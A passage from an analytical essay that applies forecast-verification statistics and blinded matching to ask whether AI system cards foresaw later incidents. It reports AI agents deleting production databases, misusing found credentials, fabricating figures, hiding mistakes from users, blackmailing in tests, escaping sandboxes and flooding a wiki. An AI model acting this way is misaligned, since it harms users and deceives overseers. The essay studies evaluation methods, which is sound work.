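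This count is only an illustration, and another reader would classify several entries differently. Most of the audit measures are hardly warnings, since each names something that Anthropic looked for, and a good score is closer to a reassurance. If we count only the token finding and the problems in the first and third lists that Anthropic reported seeing, there are 19 entries, of which two match incidents strictly and five loosely. The token finding is also included only because PocketOS drew attention to it. The count leaves out other findings that were just as specific, such as price-fixing in a simulated vending-machine business, and most of those have no recorded incident either. A warning may also be right even if no incident matches it.

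### Finley's tornado forecasts

Weather forecasters met the same counting problem in the 1880s. They deal with it by sorting every case into a two-by-two table, according to whether there was a warning and whether the event happened. In this report, a warning followed by an incident is a hit, and a warning without one is an unrealised warning. An incident that no warning described is a missed incident, and a case with neither a warning nor an incident is a correct silence.

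In 1884 John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps published forecasts of whether tornadoes would strike particular districts of the United States. The results were as follows.

| | Tornado | No tornado |
|---|---|---|
| **Finley forecast a tornado** | 28 hits | 72 unrealised warnings |
| **Finley forecast none** | 23 missed | 2,680 correct silences |

Finley was right in 28 + 2,680 = 2,708 of 2,803 cases, or 96.6%. A forecaster who never predicted a tornado would have done better, missing all 51 tornadoes but being right in the other 2,752 cases, or 98.2%. Tornadoes are so rare that this score depends almost entirely on the cases without one.

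Three other measures leave the correct silences out.

- The hit rate is the share of tornadoes that Finley forecast: 28 / (28 + 23) = 55%.
- The false alarm ratio is the share of his tornado warnings that came to nothing: 72 / (28 + 72) = 72%.
- The threat score is the number of hits divided by all cases with a warning, a tornado or both: 28 / (28 + 72 + 23) = 23%.

The forecaster who never warns has a hit rate and a threat score of zero, so Finley does better on both measures. Finley also did far better than chance. Tornadoes occurred in 51 of the 2,803 cases, or 1.8%, so 100 random warnings would have produced about two hits. Finley's 100 warnings produced 28.

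Almost every task an AI agent performs ends without an incident, so a developer who always predicted "no incident" would have a nearly perfect accuracy score. This is one reason months of safe use provide so little evidence about a report's foresight.

### Filling in the table for a system card

On the count above, the card's false alarm ratio is 38/40, or 95%, under the strict criterion and 32/40, or 80%, under the loose one. Finley's was 72%. The comparison is unfair to Anthropic in one respect. Each of Finley's forecasts covered a particular district and period, so it failed if no tornado came there in that time. The card's entries have no end date, and Anthropic did not present them as forecasts.

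The hit rate depends even more on the criterion. PocketOS is the only incident considered here in which Opus 4.6 is named, so the strict hit rate is one out of one, which means very little. The loose hit rate uses nine incidents that came after the card and involved a Claude model: PocketOS, Cline, the hiker, Anthropic's three evaluation incidents, AISI's test, the April sandbox escape, and a campaign in which three Chinese companies allegedly used fake accounts to copy Claude's abilities. Some entry in the card loosely fits every incident except the copying campaign, which gives a hit rate of 89%. An even looser reading could count that campaign as "cooperating with misuse" and raise the rate to 100%.

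That would beat Finley comfortably, but only because entries such as "misaligned behaviour" are so broad. A looser criterion counts more warnings as hits and fewer incidents as missed, so the card looks better on both measures even though there is no new evidence about its foresight.

A meaningful threat score is hard to compute because two of the card's entries match the same incident, PocketOS. Scoring by entry would count PocketOS as two hits but each missed incident as one miss. Finley's table avoids this problem because each forecast belongs to a single case.

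No one can fill in the fourth cell, correct silences, either. Finley could count the cases in which he predicted no tornado and none came. For a system card, the equivalent would be all the failures that Anthropic did not mention and that never happened, and there is no natural way to list those. Without that count, no one can use the table to calculate how many hits to expect from warnings placed at random, which is the figure that showed Finley had skill.

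### The chance of a match by luck

That number has to come from somewhere else, but it is possible to work out what follows from a given guess. Suppose a report contains *W* warnings, and each has a probability *p* of matching some incident by luck alone. One warning escapes an accidental match with probability 1 − *p*. If the warnings are independent, all of them escape with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*W*</sup>, so the chance of at least one accidental match is

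1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*W*</sup>.

This formula gives the earlier figure of 87% for 40 warnings and *p* = 0.05. If the warnings are specific enough to lower *p* to 0.005, the chance of at least one accidental match falls to 18%. To get that chance below 5%, *p* would have to be under about 0.0013, or 1 in 780.

Finley's figures show that the number of hits also matters. Each random warning would have had a 1.8% chance of coinciding with a tornado, so a hundred of them would have had an 84% chance of producing at least one hit. A single correct forecast would therefore have proved almost nothing about Finley's skill, but he had 28, which is practically impossible by luck.

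Two entries match PocketOS, but it is a single incident. By this reasoning, a strict match with one incident is weak evidence of foresight unless the warning was so specific that *p* was tiny.

The value of *p* also grows with the number of incidents on record. If an unrelated warning and incident have a one in 2,000 chance of looking alike, a single warning has about a 5% chance of an accidental match against 100 incidents, which is the higher of the two values above. As more people use agents and more incidents reach the databases, old warnings will become more likely to match one by chance. More cards also make an accidental match more likely. Five cards with 40 warnings each, at *p* = 0.005, have a 63% chance of at least one between them.

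Overlap between warnings, however, lowers the 87%. Invented facts, made-up data and hallucinations are nearly the same warning, and if the 40 entries amount to about 25 separate warnings, the figure falls to 72%.

A better reply on Anthropic's behalf is that the card gave some warnings more weight than others. The abstract names only two areas in which behaviour had got worse: skill at concealing sabotage and "overly agentic behavior in computer-use settings". With two warnings, the chance that at least one matches an incident by accident is about 10% at *p* = 0.05 and 1% at *p* = 0.005. A reader in February who asked which of the card's problems was most likely to cause trouble could reasonably have picked the overly agentic behaviour.

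This is probably the best case for saying that the card had some foresight, but it has two weaknesses. First, the abstract mentions computer use but not coding. The introduction includes coding, but it also states that none of the issues rose to concerning levels. Second, nobody had announced before April that only the abstract would count. If the incident had matched something on page 105, a supporter could have quoted that page instead, so any of the 40 entries could have been used as a match.

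### Deletions that nobody needed a test to predict

The formula deals with accidental resemblance. But even a warning that accurately describes what happened deserves little credit if the event was likely to happen anyway. This depends on the base rate, which is how often events of that type occur regardless of any warning. Coding agents, for example, had been deleting things for some time.

Crane lists several earlier cases involving Cursor. In December 2025 a member of Cursor's team acknowledged a critical bug after an agent deleted files and shut down running programs, although the user had typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING". Another user asked Cursor to find duplicate articles and watched it delete a dissertation, an operating system and personal data. HotHardware's *Claude AI Agent Confesses to Wiping a Company's Entire Database* adds that earlier in 2026 Claude was blamed for deleting a developer's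 production setup, including two and a half years of records.

The deletions continued after PocketOS. In July a newer model, Claude Opus 5, destroyed a database after confusing the production environment with a test one, as Antipov (2026) reported in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*. Backups restored only part of the data.

We can't calculate a rate from these reports, because nobody knows how many tasks the agents completed without deleting anything. But the reports suggest that someone who had never seen Anthropic's tests could have predicted in February that a coding agent would soon delete someone's live data. Suppose that person would have put the chance of a public case by the end of April at 90%, and a reader of the card would have put it at 95%. The deletion then favoured the card reader's forecast by a factor of only 0.95 / 0.90, or about 1.06.

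The token finding does better on this test as well. None of the earlier deletions, as Crane and HotHardware describe them, involved an agent that searched for credentials meant for another purpose. To use invented numbers, if an outsider would have given such a case a 10% chance and a reader of the card 30%, the incident would favour the reader's forecast by a factor of three. The token finding deserves more of the credit because it was less obvious to outsiders than the general danger of deletion.

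Railway's tests bear on the case, as do those of the model's developer. Railway's chief executive replied to Crane that the deletion should not have been possible, and added, "We have evals for this." Abdelwahab describes continuous testing of Railway's own agent, whose destructive actions wait for a user's approval. The agent at PocketOS bypassed that product and called an older part of Railway's interface directly. Anyone who had taken those tests as a forecast that agents would not delete customers' volumes would have been wrong, and a tally that included only Anthropic's card would omit Railway's tests.

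### Issuing a warning and getting credit for it

Anthropic could object that counting unrealised warnings penalises caution. Missing a serious failure can do far more harm than raising a false alarm, so a developer ought to publish warnings even if most of them never come true. Tornado forecasters accept many false alarms for the same reason.

This policy is sound. A precaution that costs *C* and would prevent a loss *L* is worth taking when the chance of the loss is greater than *C* / *L*. Suppose a small firm would spend $500 checking what its access tokens can do, and a deleted database would cost it $50,000. The check pays for itself if the chance of a deletion it would prevent is above 1%. Even if only one warning in twenty (5%) comes true, as in the strict count above, the firm should act on a warning of this kind.

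The argument justifies issuing the warning, but credit for foresight requires more. A forecaster could predict a tornado in every one of Finley's 2,803 cases. If tornadoes were deadly enough and taking shelter easy enough, people might be wise to follow the advice. The hit rate would be 100%, but the false alarm ratio would be 98.2% and the threat score 1.8%, and the forecaster would have shown no knowledge of where tornadoes will strike. To show foresight, a forecaster has to warn more often where the event is coming than where it is not.

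If testers list every failure they can think of because overlooking one could do serious harm, a later incident will probably match something on the list, and the match is little evidence of good judgment. A developer cannot use that potential harm to excuse the warnings that matched no incident and then present the one that came true as a prediction.

Long lists of warnings are also harder to use for the people they are supposed to protect. A customer who read the Opus 4.6 card in February would have found the token cases among sycophancy scores, fabricated stock prices and refusals to help with safety research, with no estimate of how likely each was to cause damage in ordinary use. Even a customer who picked out the right warning would have needed to know that a token for managing web domains could also delete a database. Crane writes that PocketOS would never have stored the token if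 it had known this.

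## Why a warning may have no recorded incident

On the looser count, 32 of the 40 entries in the Opus 4.6 card matched no recorded incident. Some of those warnings may have been wrong. Others may describe failures that haven't happened yet, that somebody prevented, or that happened but were never publicly recorded. The number of matches doesn't distinguish between these cases, although only a wrong warning counts against the evaluation.

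| Explanation | Evidence that would support it | Effect on the count of hits |
|---|---|---|
| The warning was wrong | The conditions arose often and the model behaved well | None |
| Its time has not come | The conditions have been rare but are becoming common | Too low for now |
| Someone acted on it and prevented the harm | Under the same conditions, models without the fix cause incidents and models with it do not | Too low |
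| The harm happened but nobody recorded it | A search of logs or other private records finds cases | Too low |

### Wrong or early

If incidents are independent and the expected number in a year is λ, the chance of a year with none is e^(−λ). For blackmail, the earlier guesses about how often the dangerous conditions arise gave either 96 cases a year or about one a century. If the record is complete, a year with no cases would practically rule out the higher guess, but under the lower guess such a year has a 99% chance of happening.

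A lack of recorded incidents cannot by itself show that a warning was wrong, but usage logs might. Suppose a developer found 1,000 occasions on which an agent learned that it was about to be replaced and also held damaging information about the person replacing it. If the agent behaved properly every time, the warning would look wrong for that model. If the developer found no such occasions, the lack of incidents would be very weak evidence of how the model would behave if one arose.

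The conditions may also become more common. If the expected number of incidents stays at 0.1 a year, the chance of at least one within five years is 39%. If it starts at 0.1 and doubles every year because people use agents for more things, the chance is 95%, even if the model doesn't change. Anthropic said in 2025 that it expected the risk to grow in this way, and Lynch and colleagues want developers to deal with the newer failure modes they describe before giving agents more authority. An absence of recorded incidents in 2026 would hardly contradict either of them.

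Someone can always defend a warning with no deadline by saying that the incident hasn't happened yet. A count made after ten years will also include more chance matches than an earlier count, along with more correct predictions.

### Did retraining prevent blackmail?

Anthropic acted on the blackmail finding. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) traces the behaviour mainly to a gap in training. Most of the training meant to make Claude 4 harmless used ordinary chats with no examples of tool use, so the model had learned little about how to behave as an agent.

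They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which an AI resisted temptations similar to those in the test. This reduced harmful behaviour only from 22% to 15%, averaged over blackmail and two similar scenarios. Training on transcripts in which the AI also reasoned about its values cut the rate to about 3%, and a larger set of these transcripts cut it to about 1%. A set of chats one twenty-eighth that size did as well, even though the user faced the ethical dilemma in those chats and the AI only gave advice. According to The Next Web (2026), every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has scored zero on the test.

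These experiments are good evidence that retraining changed how the models behave in tests. To prevent real incidents, it also needed real occasions to work on. If the dangerous situation arises *E* times, and retraining lowers the blackmail rate from *r*₀ to *r*₁, then

expected incidents prevented = *E* × (*r*₀ − *r*₁).

If *E* is zero, retraining prevented nothing, however much the test score improved.

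Models that did not get the fix are the most useful comparison. People used Claude Opus 4 for months before the retrained models came out, and no blackmail by it is on record. In the 2025 study, models from Google, xAI and DeepSeek also blackmailed in most runs, yet there is no known case from them in real use either. The fix cannot explain why models without it have no recorded incidents, but the rarity of situations that lead to blackmail can. The researchers noted that real uses typically offer an agent other options (Fortune, 2025). Other developers may have quietly retrained their models too, which would make them a poor comparison group, but that would not explain the lack of incidents in the months before anyone had a fix.

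Better evidence would require some incidents to compare. Suppose that retrained and older models faced the situation equally often. If the training made no difference, the chance that ten cases of blackmail would all come from the older models is about one in 1,000. With only three cases, the chance is one in eight. If neither group produced any cases, we can't learn anything about the training from the comparison.

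To learn more without waiting for a blackmail incident, developers could search usage logs for situations in which an agent faced replacement and had leverage over a person. They could then recreate those situations in a closed environment and test both an older model and a retrained one in them. If the older model often chose blackmail and the retrained one did not, developers could estimate the harm prevented from the number of such situations. If a wide search found none, their rarity would better explain the lack of recorded incidents.

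A fix may also work only in situations close to the test. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios resembling the test, and its blackmail rate fell to nearly zero. But Kutasov and colleagues found that in situations far from that training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5. They conclude that training close to a test can make misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much in general, and they caution that a score of zero does not guarantee safety. The training therefore made Sonnet 4.5's score unreliable evidence that agentic misalignment had been prevented.

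The attack on Scott Shambaugh came in February 2026, after the retraining, but nobody knows which model wrote the post, so the attack can't count as evidence for or against the broader version of the fix.

### Credit for incidents and for silence

Someone defending the blackmail study could cite the matplotlib attack as a sign that it foresaw real events, and the lack of actual blackmail as a sign that Anthropic heeded it. Lynch and colleagues mention both the attack and Anthropic's progress in the introduction to their follow-up, but they do not claim credit for foresight from either. Each argument may be reasonable alone, but together they leave no outcome that would count against the study.

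If an incident would raise a person's confidence that an evaluation has foresight, the absence of one must lower it. This follows from probability theory, because confidence before the outcome must equal the average of what it would be after an incident and after none, weighted by how likely each is. Suppose the confidence is 50%, an incident has a 20% chance of happening within a year, and an incident would raise the confidence to 70%. Then a year without one must lower it to 45%, because 0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 45% = 50%. The drop is small when incidents are unlikely.

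A developer can still claim that a fix prevented incidents if it makes this a separate claim that evidence could disprove. For blackmail, Anthropic could have said in 2025 which models would get the new training and predicted that only the others would blackmail people. An incident with a retrained model would then count against the fix. Without such a comparison, an unrealised warning should still count as unrealised, with a note that the fix may have prevented an incident.

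Judging warnings by later incidents is a little unfair to good safety work, because a warning that leads to a complete fix prevents the incidents that would have confirmed it. The blackmail study also led Anthropic to find a gap in its training, which would be worth knowing about even if no agent was ever going to blackmail anyone.

### How an incident becomes public

Before an incident can match a warning, someone has to notice it, realise that an AI system was responsible, and tell other people. Then a journalist or a volunteer has to write it up. If each of these four steps happened half the time, the record would contain about 6% of incidents.

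Even an organisation that was attacked may not notice. Anthropic's models entered other organisations' systems during tests, and the two organisations Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

The later steps depend heavily on people volunteering information. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, describe the main independent databases as voluntary and crowdsourced. Most of the AI Incident Database's top contributors come from civil society, so it receives less information from companies and governments, which often know more. As of July 2025, only China and the European Union had adopted reporting mandates for general-purpose AI. For comparison, Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft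 are reported to the US aviation regulator, which runs at least eight voluntary reporting programmes for different kinds of aviation worker.

Existing reporting rules also have gaps. In September 2026 outside researchers found about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a German software wiki that had received some 20 edits in the previous decade. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) recounts how they rebuilt the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history. OpenAI then acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's leaders had known about it for weeks. OpenAI had signed an EU code with deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but the episode did not clearly fit either category.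 Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the US transparency laws passed so far would not cover such events either.

Late entries also lead people to mistake the disclosure date for the event date, as Clayton Bax did. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) is dated 1 September, although the events took place between April and July. Relying on disclosure dates can make the count of hits too high.

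Under-reporting makes the incident count too low, but it does not always make a report look worse than it should. If eight of the 32 unmatched entries in the Opus 4.6 card had each come true in one unrecorded incident, the card would have 16 loose matches instead of eight, and its false alarm ratio would fall from 80% to 60%. But some unrecorded incidents will match no entry. If there were also 20 of those, the card would have described 16 of 37 incidents instead of eight of nine, and its hit rate would fall from 89% to 43%.

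Comparing two independent searches could give a rough idea of how many incidents are missing from the record. If one search finds 60 incidents, another finds 40, and 12 appear in both, the first search found 30% of the incidents in the second. This suggests that its 60 incidents are also about 30% of the total, which would be about 200. The present databases are badly suited to this method because they draw on much the same news stories, and the resulting overlap makes the record look more complete than it is.

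A developer can also look for incidents that its users missed. OpenAI describes using AI models to search real conversations for subtle signs in users' reactions that something went wrong, even where the users did not realise it. If a search like this covered many conversations and found nothing like the harm a warning described, it would be less plausible that the harm had happened but gone unrecorded.

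### METR's collection of agent incidents

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has tried to collect incidents without relying on the news. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which an agent took steps clearly against its user's intention. It grades each case for overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task, and for deception. In 25 cases the agent showed some overreach and some deception. In five it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review, but no agent effectively disabled monitoring or erased the logs.

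Eighteen of the cases come from METR's own tests of what models can do. METR chose them as the most interesting of more than 100 solutions it judged to be cheating, so they don't show how often models cheat. Another 24 come from public documents. METR had an AI agent search these documents and kept every individual case described in enough detail. Companies shared the last two anonymously. METR leaves out tests designed to elicit misbehaviour, such as the blackmail study, and it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies failed to catch or report.

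Of the 24 public cases, 21 come from Anthropic's system cards and three from an OpenAI blog post. Thirteen are from the Mythos Preview card, seven from the Opus 4.7 card and one from the Opus 4.6 card. METR believes most of the 24 happened in real use, so many may well qualify as incidents.

Incidents that METR took from the cards can't be used to test whether the cards had foresight. Anyone who checked the Opus 4.6 card against METR's list would find a perfect match for one passage, because METR took the case from that passage. They would be counting the same event as both the warning and the incident.

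Requiring the incident to come after the card solves only the simple form of this problem, because a warning can also affect which incidents the developer detects. A developer that has warned about agents taking credentials will probably monitor for it and report what it catches in the next card, perhaps in the same words. It is less likely to detect failures it never thought of. Its own record would then overrepresent the incidents it had warned about, even if everyone involved was honest.

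OpenAI has described a practice that makes this worse. According to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*, the company wrote that it had often held back cases of misalignment until it could publish several together, or added them to the system cards of new models. So an old incident can first appear in a document that people will later search for warnings.

Incidents that outsiders report are better evidence than those that only the developer has reported, so a count could list the two separately. Jer Crane described the PocketOS deletion as a customer, and Shambaugh described the attack on himself. Neither helped write the earlier tests.

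METR's list also shows how much a record of incidents depends on who publishes them. Anthropic supplied seven times as many of the public cases as OpenAI, but that may be because it documented more of them. A company that published nothing would have no incidents on the list and would look safer than either.

### What companies had not disclosed

On 16 September 2026 OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* together with reports on six cases. In one, a model looking up earnings figures searched public code for exposed access keys, used one without permission, and made up the figures when it still could not find them. In another, a model had correctly worked out which lakes were larger than a given size. When asked for a source, it uploaded its own file to the internet so that it could cite it, and did not tell the user it had done so. In a third, agents working together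 put a workbook on public hosting services despite instructions to use only local files. The other three took place inside OpenAI's systems and included models that hid their mistakes in summaries of their work.

Incidents can go undisclosed for months. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) dates the first of the uploads to October. According to Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*, OpenAI discovered the lake case on 25 May 2026 and published it 114 days later, so anyone counting hits in August could not have included it. OpenAI also took 84 days to notify an Australian government agency that the company's agents had got into a statistics portal, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security*.

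The new framework should shorten some of these delays. Any employee can flag a case, and OpenAI aims to publish straightforward cases within six business days and cases that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases, especially those involving other organisations, can take longer. But the framework is voluntary, and OpenAI decides what to publish. OpenAI also warns that the six reports do not reflect how often misalignment occurs.

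Ten days later, a report on the news site Axios suggested that much remained private. *Scoop* (Mills, 2026) cites unnamed sources who said that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of cases in which models took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. The AI Incident Database, by contrast, had a little over 1,200 entries when CSET counted them.

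The two figures measure different things. The cases under review include failed attempts as well as successful ones, and some come from tests in which the companies were trying to make models misbehave. Most are not known to have caused harm. Extensive testing can also produce many cases even when the rate is low. Mills notes that Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5% of runs of one test, in which the task could not be completed any other way. At that rate, a million runs would produce 15,000 attempts.

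Most of these cases would therefore not count as incidents. But if there were 20,000 of them and only 1% qualified, they would add 200 incidents, far more than the nine in the Opus 4.6 count. Nobody outside the companies can say whether most of those 200 would match existing warnings or be things no card had described.

### Comparing lists of risks with incidents

*The AI Model Risk Catalog*, by Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, is a large study of developers' warnings that doesn't rely on any one company. It uses 461,181 model cards collected from Hugging Face in July 2024. A model card is a description, usually short, that a developer attaches to a model. Most of the cards had no section on risks. Of the 64,116 that did, about 85% had nothing substantive in that section, usually because the developer hadn't filled in the site's template.

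The researchers removed exact copies, leaving 2,672 cards, and had GPT-4o extract each risk as a short phrase. After merging near-duplicates by software and by hand, they had 2,863 distinct risks. They compared these developers' risks with 967 that researchers had listed in the MIT Risk Repository and with 869 incidents in the AI Incident Database. GPT-4o sorted the developers' risks and the incidents into seven categories, and its labels matched human labels for 84% of a sample of 50 risks.

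Bias and toxic content made up 44% of developers' mentions and 27% of incidents. Technical failures and limitations made up 37% of mentions and 24% of incidents. The lists differ more in the other five categories.

| Category | Developers' mentions | Researchers' risks | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
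| Social, economic and environmental harm | Under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

The share developers gave to malicious use was less than a fifth of its share among incidents. Much of this category is fraud, such as scams that use faked videos of real people. Rao and colleagues suggest that both groups of experts overlook such harms because the harms depend on unpredictable human behaviour.

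The study compares the shares of whole categories and does not match individual warnings to later incidents. An incident could have happened before the card was written, or involved a kind of system the card did not cover. For example, one incident in the paper involved a warehouse robot that punctured a can of bear spray, whereas most models on Hugging Face are language models. Many of the developers' phrases, such as "makes mistakes", are also so broad that they would loosely match hundreds of incidents. The number of warnings in a category does not show how many of them matched a later incident.

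The gap in social and economic harms raises the same question as the unmatched entries in the Opus 4.6 card. Researchers listed these harms more than four times as often as they appear among incidents. Rao and colleagues call this forward-looking, because such harms develop slowly and are harder to trace, so the news is less likely to cover them. That is plausible, and it would mean that a count based on the database misses some of the researchers' correct warnings. But the figures would be the same if the researchers had been too worried. Rao and colleagues call it a blind spot when experts mention a harm less often than it occurs, and forward-thinking when researchers mention one more often. On that reading, it is hard to see what pattern of incidents could show that researchers had warned too much.

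Telling these explanations apart requires evidence from outside the news, such as employment records for a warning about lost jobs. If those records showed the predicted job losses only where firms had adopted AI, the harm would be real and missing from the database. If they showed no difference between those places and others after widespread adoption, the warning would start to look wrong.

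## Matching reports to incidents without knowing the answer

Anyone who knows what happened in an incident can usually find a passage in an earlier report that seems to fit it. A harder test is to pick the matching report from several without being told which one it is. If people can do this more often than chance, the report probably contains something specific to the incident. Nobody seems to have tried this with system cards yet, but parapsychologists used a similar test in the 1970s, and we can learn from their mistakes.

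### How a blinded match works

The test has six steps.

1. The researchers choose incidents by a rule, such as every case in the AI Incident Database from February to July 2026 in which an agent acted without permission and the record names its model. They do this before they read the reports, so that they can't leave out incidents that fit badly.
2. For each incident, the true report is the last system card that the developer published for that model before the event.
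3. One editor removes names, dates and other identifying details from the incidents, and another does the same for the reports. Neither sees the other's material.
4. The researchers put each true report in random order with several decoys, which are reports unrelated to the incident.
5. Judges work separately and pick the report that best describes each incident.
6. The researchers count the correct picks and compare the total with what guessing would produce.

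The first two steps exclude some well-known cases. The attack on the matplotlib maintainer doesn't qualify, because nobody knows which model wrote the post. The PocketOS deletion does, because the agent was running Claude Opus 4.6.

A matching rule can also include cases that don't belong. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to search the AI Incident Database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. Of the 12 full matches for 2025, three were reports of safety tests. A test of foresight would have to exclude those three, because otherwise an evaluation could get credit for predicting another evaluation.

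System cards are long, so the researchers may want to show judges a single passage from each, but this can inflate the judges' accuracy. Suppose a card has 40 passages, none with any real connection to the incident, and someone who knows the incident picks the one that fits best. The judges then see it beside one randomly chosen passage from each of three decoys. Each of the 43 passages is equally likely to be the best fit overall, so judges who choose the best-fitting passage would be right 40 times out of 43, or 93% of the time, even though the card showed no foresight. To avoid this, the same person should pick the best passage from every report, including the decoys, without knowing which report is the true one. The reports should also have about the same number of passages to choose from.

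### An example with 12 incidents

Suppose there are 12 incidents, each with one true report and three decoys. A judge who guesses has a one in four chance of being right each time, so the expected number of correct picks is 12 × ¼ = 3. If the picks are independent, the chance of exactly *k* correct picks is

C(12, *k*) × 0.25<sup>*k*</sup> × 0.75<sup>12 − *k*</sup>,

where C(12, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* incidents out of 12. Adding up the chances gives the following table.

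| Correct picks | Chance by guessing |
|---|---|
| 4 or more | 35% |
| 5 or more | 16% |
| 6 or more | 5.4% |
| 7 or more | 1.4% |
| 8 or more | 0.3% |

Seven correct picks would therefore be fairly good evidence that the judges were doing more than guessing. Five would be unremarkable, even though an essay describing five striking matches could be persuasive.

A poor score is harder to interpret, because 12 incidents is a small sample. If the reports were informative enough for a judge to be right half the time, the judge would have only a 39% chance of scoring seven or more. With 24 incidents, that judge would have a 73% chance of scoring 11 or more, compared with 2.1% for a judge who was guessing.

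Adding judges doesn't solve this problem. Five judges make 60 picks between them, but there are still only 12 incidents, and a misleading detail in one incident may fool all five judges. The simplest approach is to take the most common pick for each incident and count it once.

### Remote viewing and the leftover cues

Remote viewing is the supposed ability to describe a distant place by psychic means. The physicists Russell Targ and Harold Puthoff tested it in the 1970s at SRI International, a research institute in California. While a team visited a randomly chosen place, a subject in the laboratory described whatever came to mind. After a series of sessions, a judge received the transcripts and a list of the places, visited each place, and ranked the transcripts by how well they matched it.

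The first results came from a series of nine sessions. The judge ranked the right transcript first for seven of the places, according to the National Academies' *Paranormal Phenomena*, a chapter in a review of the US military's interest in the subject. Guessing would have produced about one correct match. Puthoff and Targ calculated that such a result would occur by chance about three times in a million.

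In *Information transmission in remote viewing experiments*, the psychologists Marks and Kammann (1978) reported that they had repeated the experiments and could not confirm the finding. Marks later obtained transcripts from the SRI judge and found that they contained much more than descriptions of places (*Remote Viewing Revisited*, 1982). Some had dates on them, and in others the subject or the experimenter mentioned places from earlier sessions. In one, the subject complained of being distracted because the traveller had said "I'll see you in church" on leaving. The judge's list for the first series also gave the places in the order the team had visited them, so anyone who could put the transcripts in order could match them to the places.

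Marks gave people in New Zealand the list of places and these leftover cues, without any of the descriptions. They matched the first series to the places as accurately as the original judge had. For six transcripts from the second series, three such judges had rank totals of 10, 8 and 8. The original judge's total was 9, and a perfect total would be 6.

This shows that a judge could have got the same results even if the descriptions contained no information. It doesn't prove that the original judge relied on the cues, and Targ and Puthoff argued that the cues could not account for the first series.

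The National Academies considered another flaw more serious. After each session, the experimenters took the subject to the target place. A subject who had just visited a tower would probably avoid describing a tower next time, which made the next transcript a worse match for the tower and so a better match for the other places. Editing the transcript could not remove this cue, because the cue was an omission. The remedy was to give each session its own set of possible places, one real target and several decoys.

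System cards can contain cues of both kinds. OpenAI revised its card for GPT-6 Astra to explain how one test related to a real incident in July 2026, so a judge could match the revised card to that incident from the explanation alone. Researchers should use the version that was public before the incident. Less obviously, developers may stress or avoid certain topics in a card because they know about earlier incidents.

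The researchers could check their result with a version of Marks's experiment. They would give some judges only details that should be irrelevant, such as each report's length, headings and style, with the findings removed. If these judges also beat chance, the main result can't be trusted.

### Shuffling the answers

The one-in-four calculation assumes that each pick is independent. This was false in the early remote-viewing studies, because a judge who had matched a transcript to one place was unlikely to match it to another. With two places and two transcripts, such a judge gets either both right or both wrong, so the chance of a perfect score is 50%, whereas assuming independence gives 25%. The National Academies cite a recalculation of six early experiments that allowed for this. Puthoff and Targ had reported five of the six as statistically significant, but only two were still significant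 after the recalculation.

A permutation test avoids the assumption. Suppose a judge compares five incidents with five reports and scores each of the 25 possible pairs from 0 to 10 for fit. The researchers add up the scores of the five true pairs. They then assign the reports to the incidents in every possible way and calculate the total each time. There are 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 arrangements, including the true one. If only three of the 120 have a total at least as high as the true arrangement's, the chance of doing so well by luck is 3/120, or 2.5%. With many more reports, there are too many arrangements to list, so a computer tries several thousand at random.

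Shuffling also accounts for judges who favor one report. Marks describes an experiment in which people tried to describe a distant mineral sample by psychic means. Judges matched eight of 33 descriptions correctly, when chance would give 3.3. But the descriptions tended to resemble opals or salt whatever the target was, and five of the eight correct matches came when the target was one of those two. For the other eight minerals, the judges were right three times in 23, about what chance would give.

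A vivid system card could have the same effect. If a judge gives it 9 out of 10 for every incident, it adds 9 to the total in all 120 arrangements, so it doesn't raise the true arrangement's total relative to the others.

When incidents are linked, the researchers should shuffle them as a group rather than one by one. Anthropic's three break-ins during its cybersecurity tests, for example, all followed from the same misunderstanding about internet access. Suppose the 12 incidents in the earlier example form four groups of three, and the judges see the same four reports for every incident in a group. A judge who makes the same pick throughout each group gets all three right or all three wrong. Getting seven or more correct then requires at least three correct groups, which has a 5.1% chance if the judge is guessing, compared with 1.4% for 12 separate incidents.

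The test is fair only if any of the shuffled reports could have been the true match. It must exclude reports published after the incident, since they may mention it. A long report on coding agents would also stand out among short reports on medical chatbots, and judges could match it to a coding incident by subject alone.

### What each decoy tests

A high score shows only that the true report fitted better than the decoys did, so its meaning depends on what the decoys were.

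| Decoys | Question | What scores near chance would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Cards for other models from the same months | Is the finding specific to its model? | It fits other models about as well |
| The card for the model's predecessor | Did the new tests add anything? | Readers already had much the same warning |
| A generic list of risks written before the card | Did the evaluation add to common knowledge? | Someone could have given the warning without testing the model |
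| Reports on unrelated products | Can the judges do the task? | Something is wrong with the judges or the materials |

The last row is useful only as a check. Judges would easily see that a coding agent's card doesn't match a report on a warehouse robot, so a study that used only such decoys would make almost any card seem to have predicted its incident.

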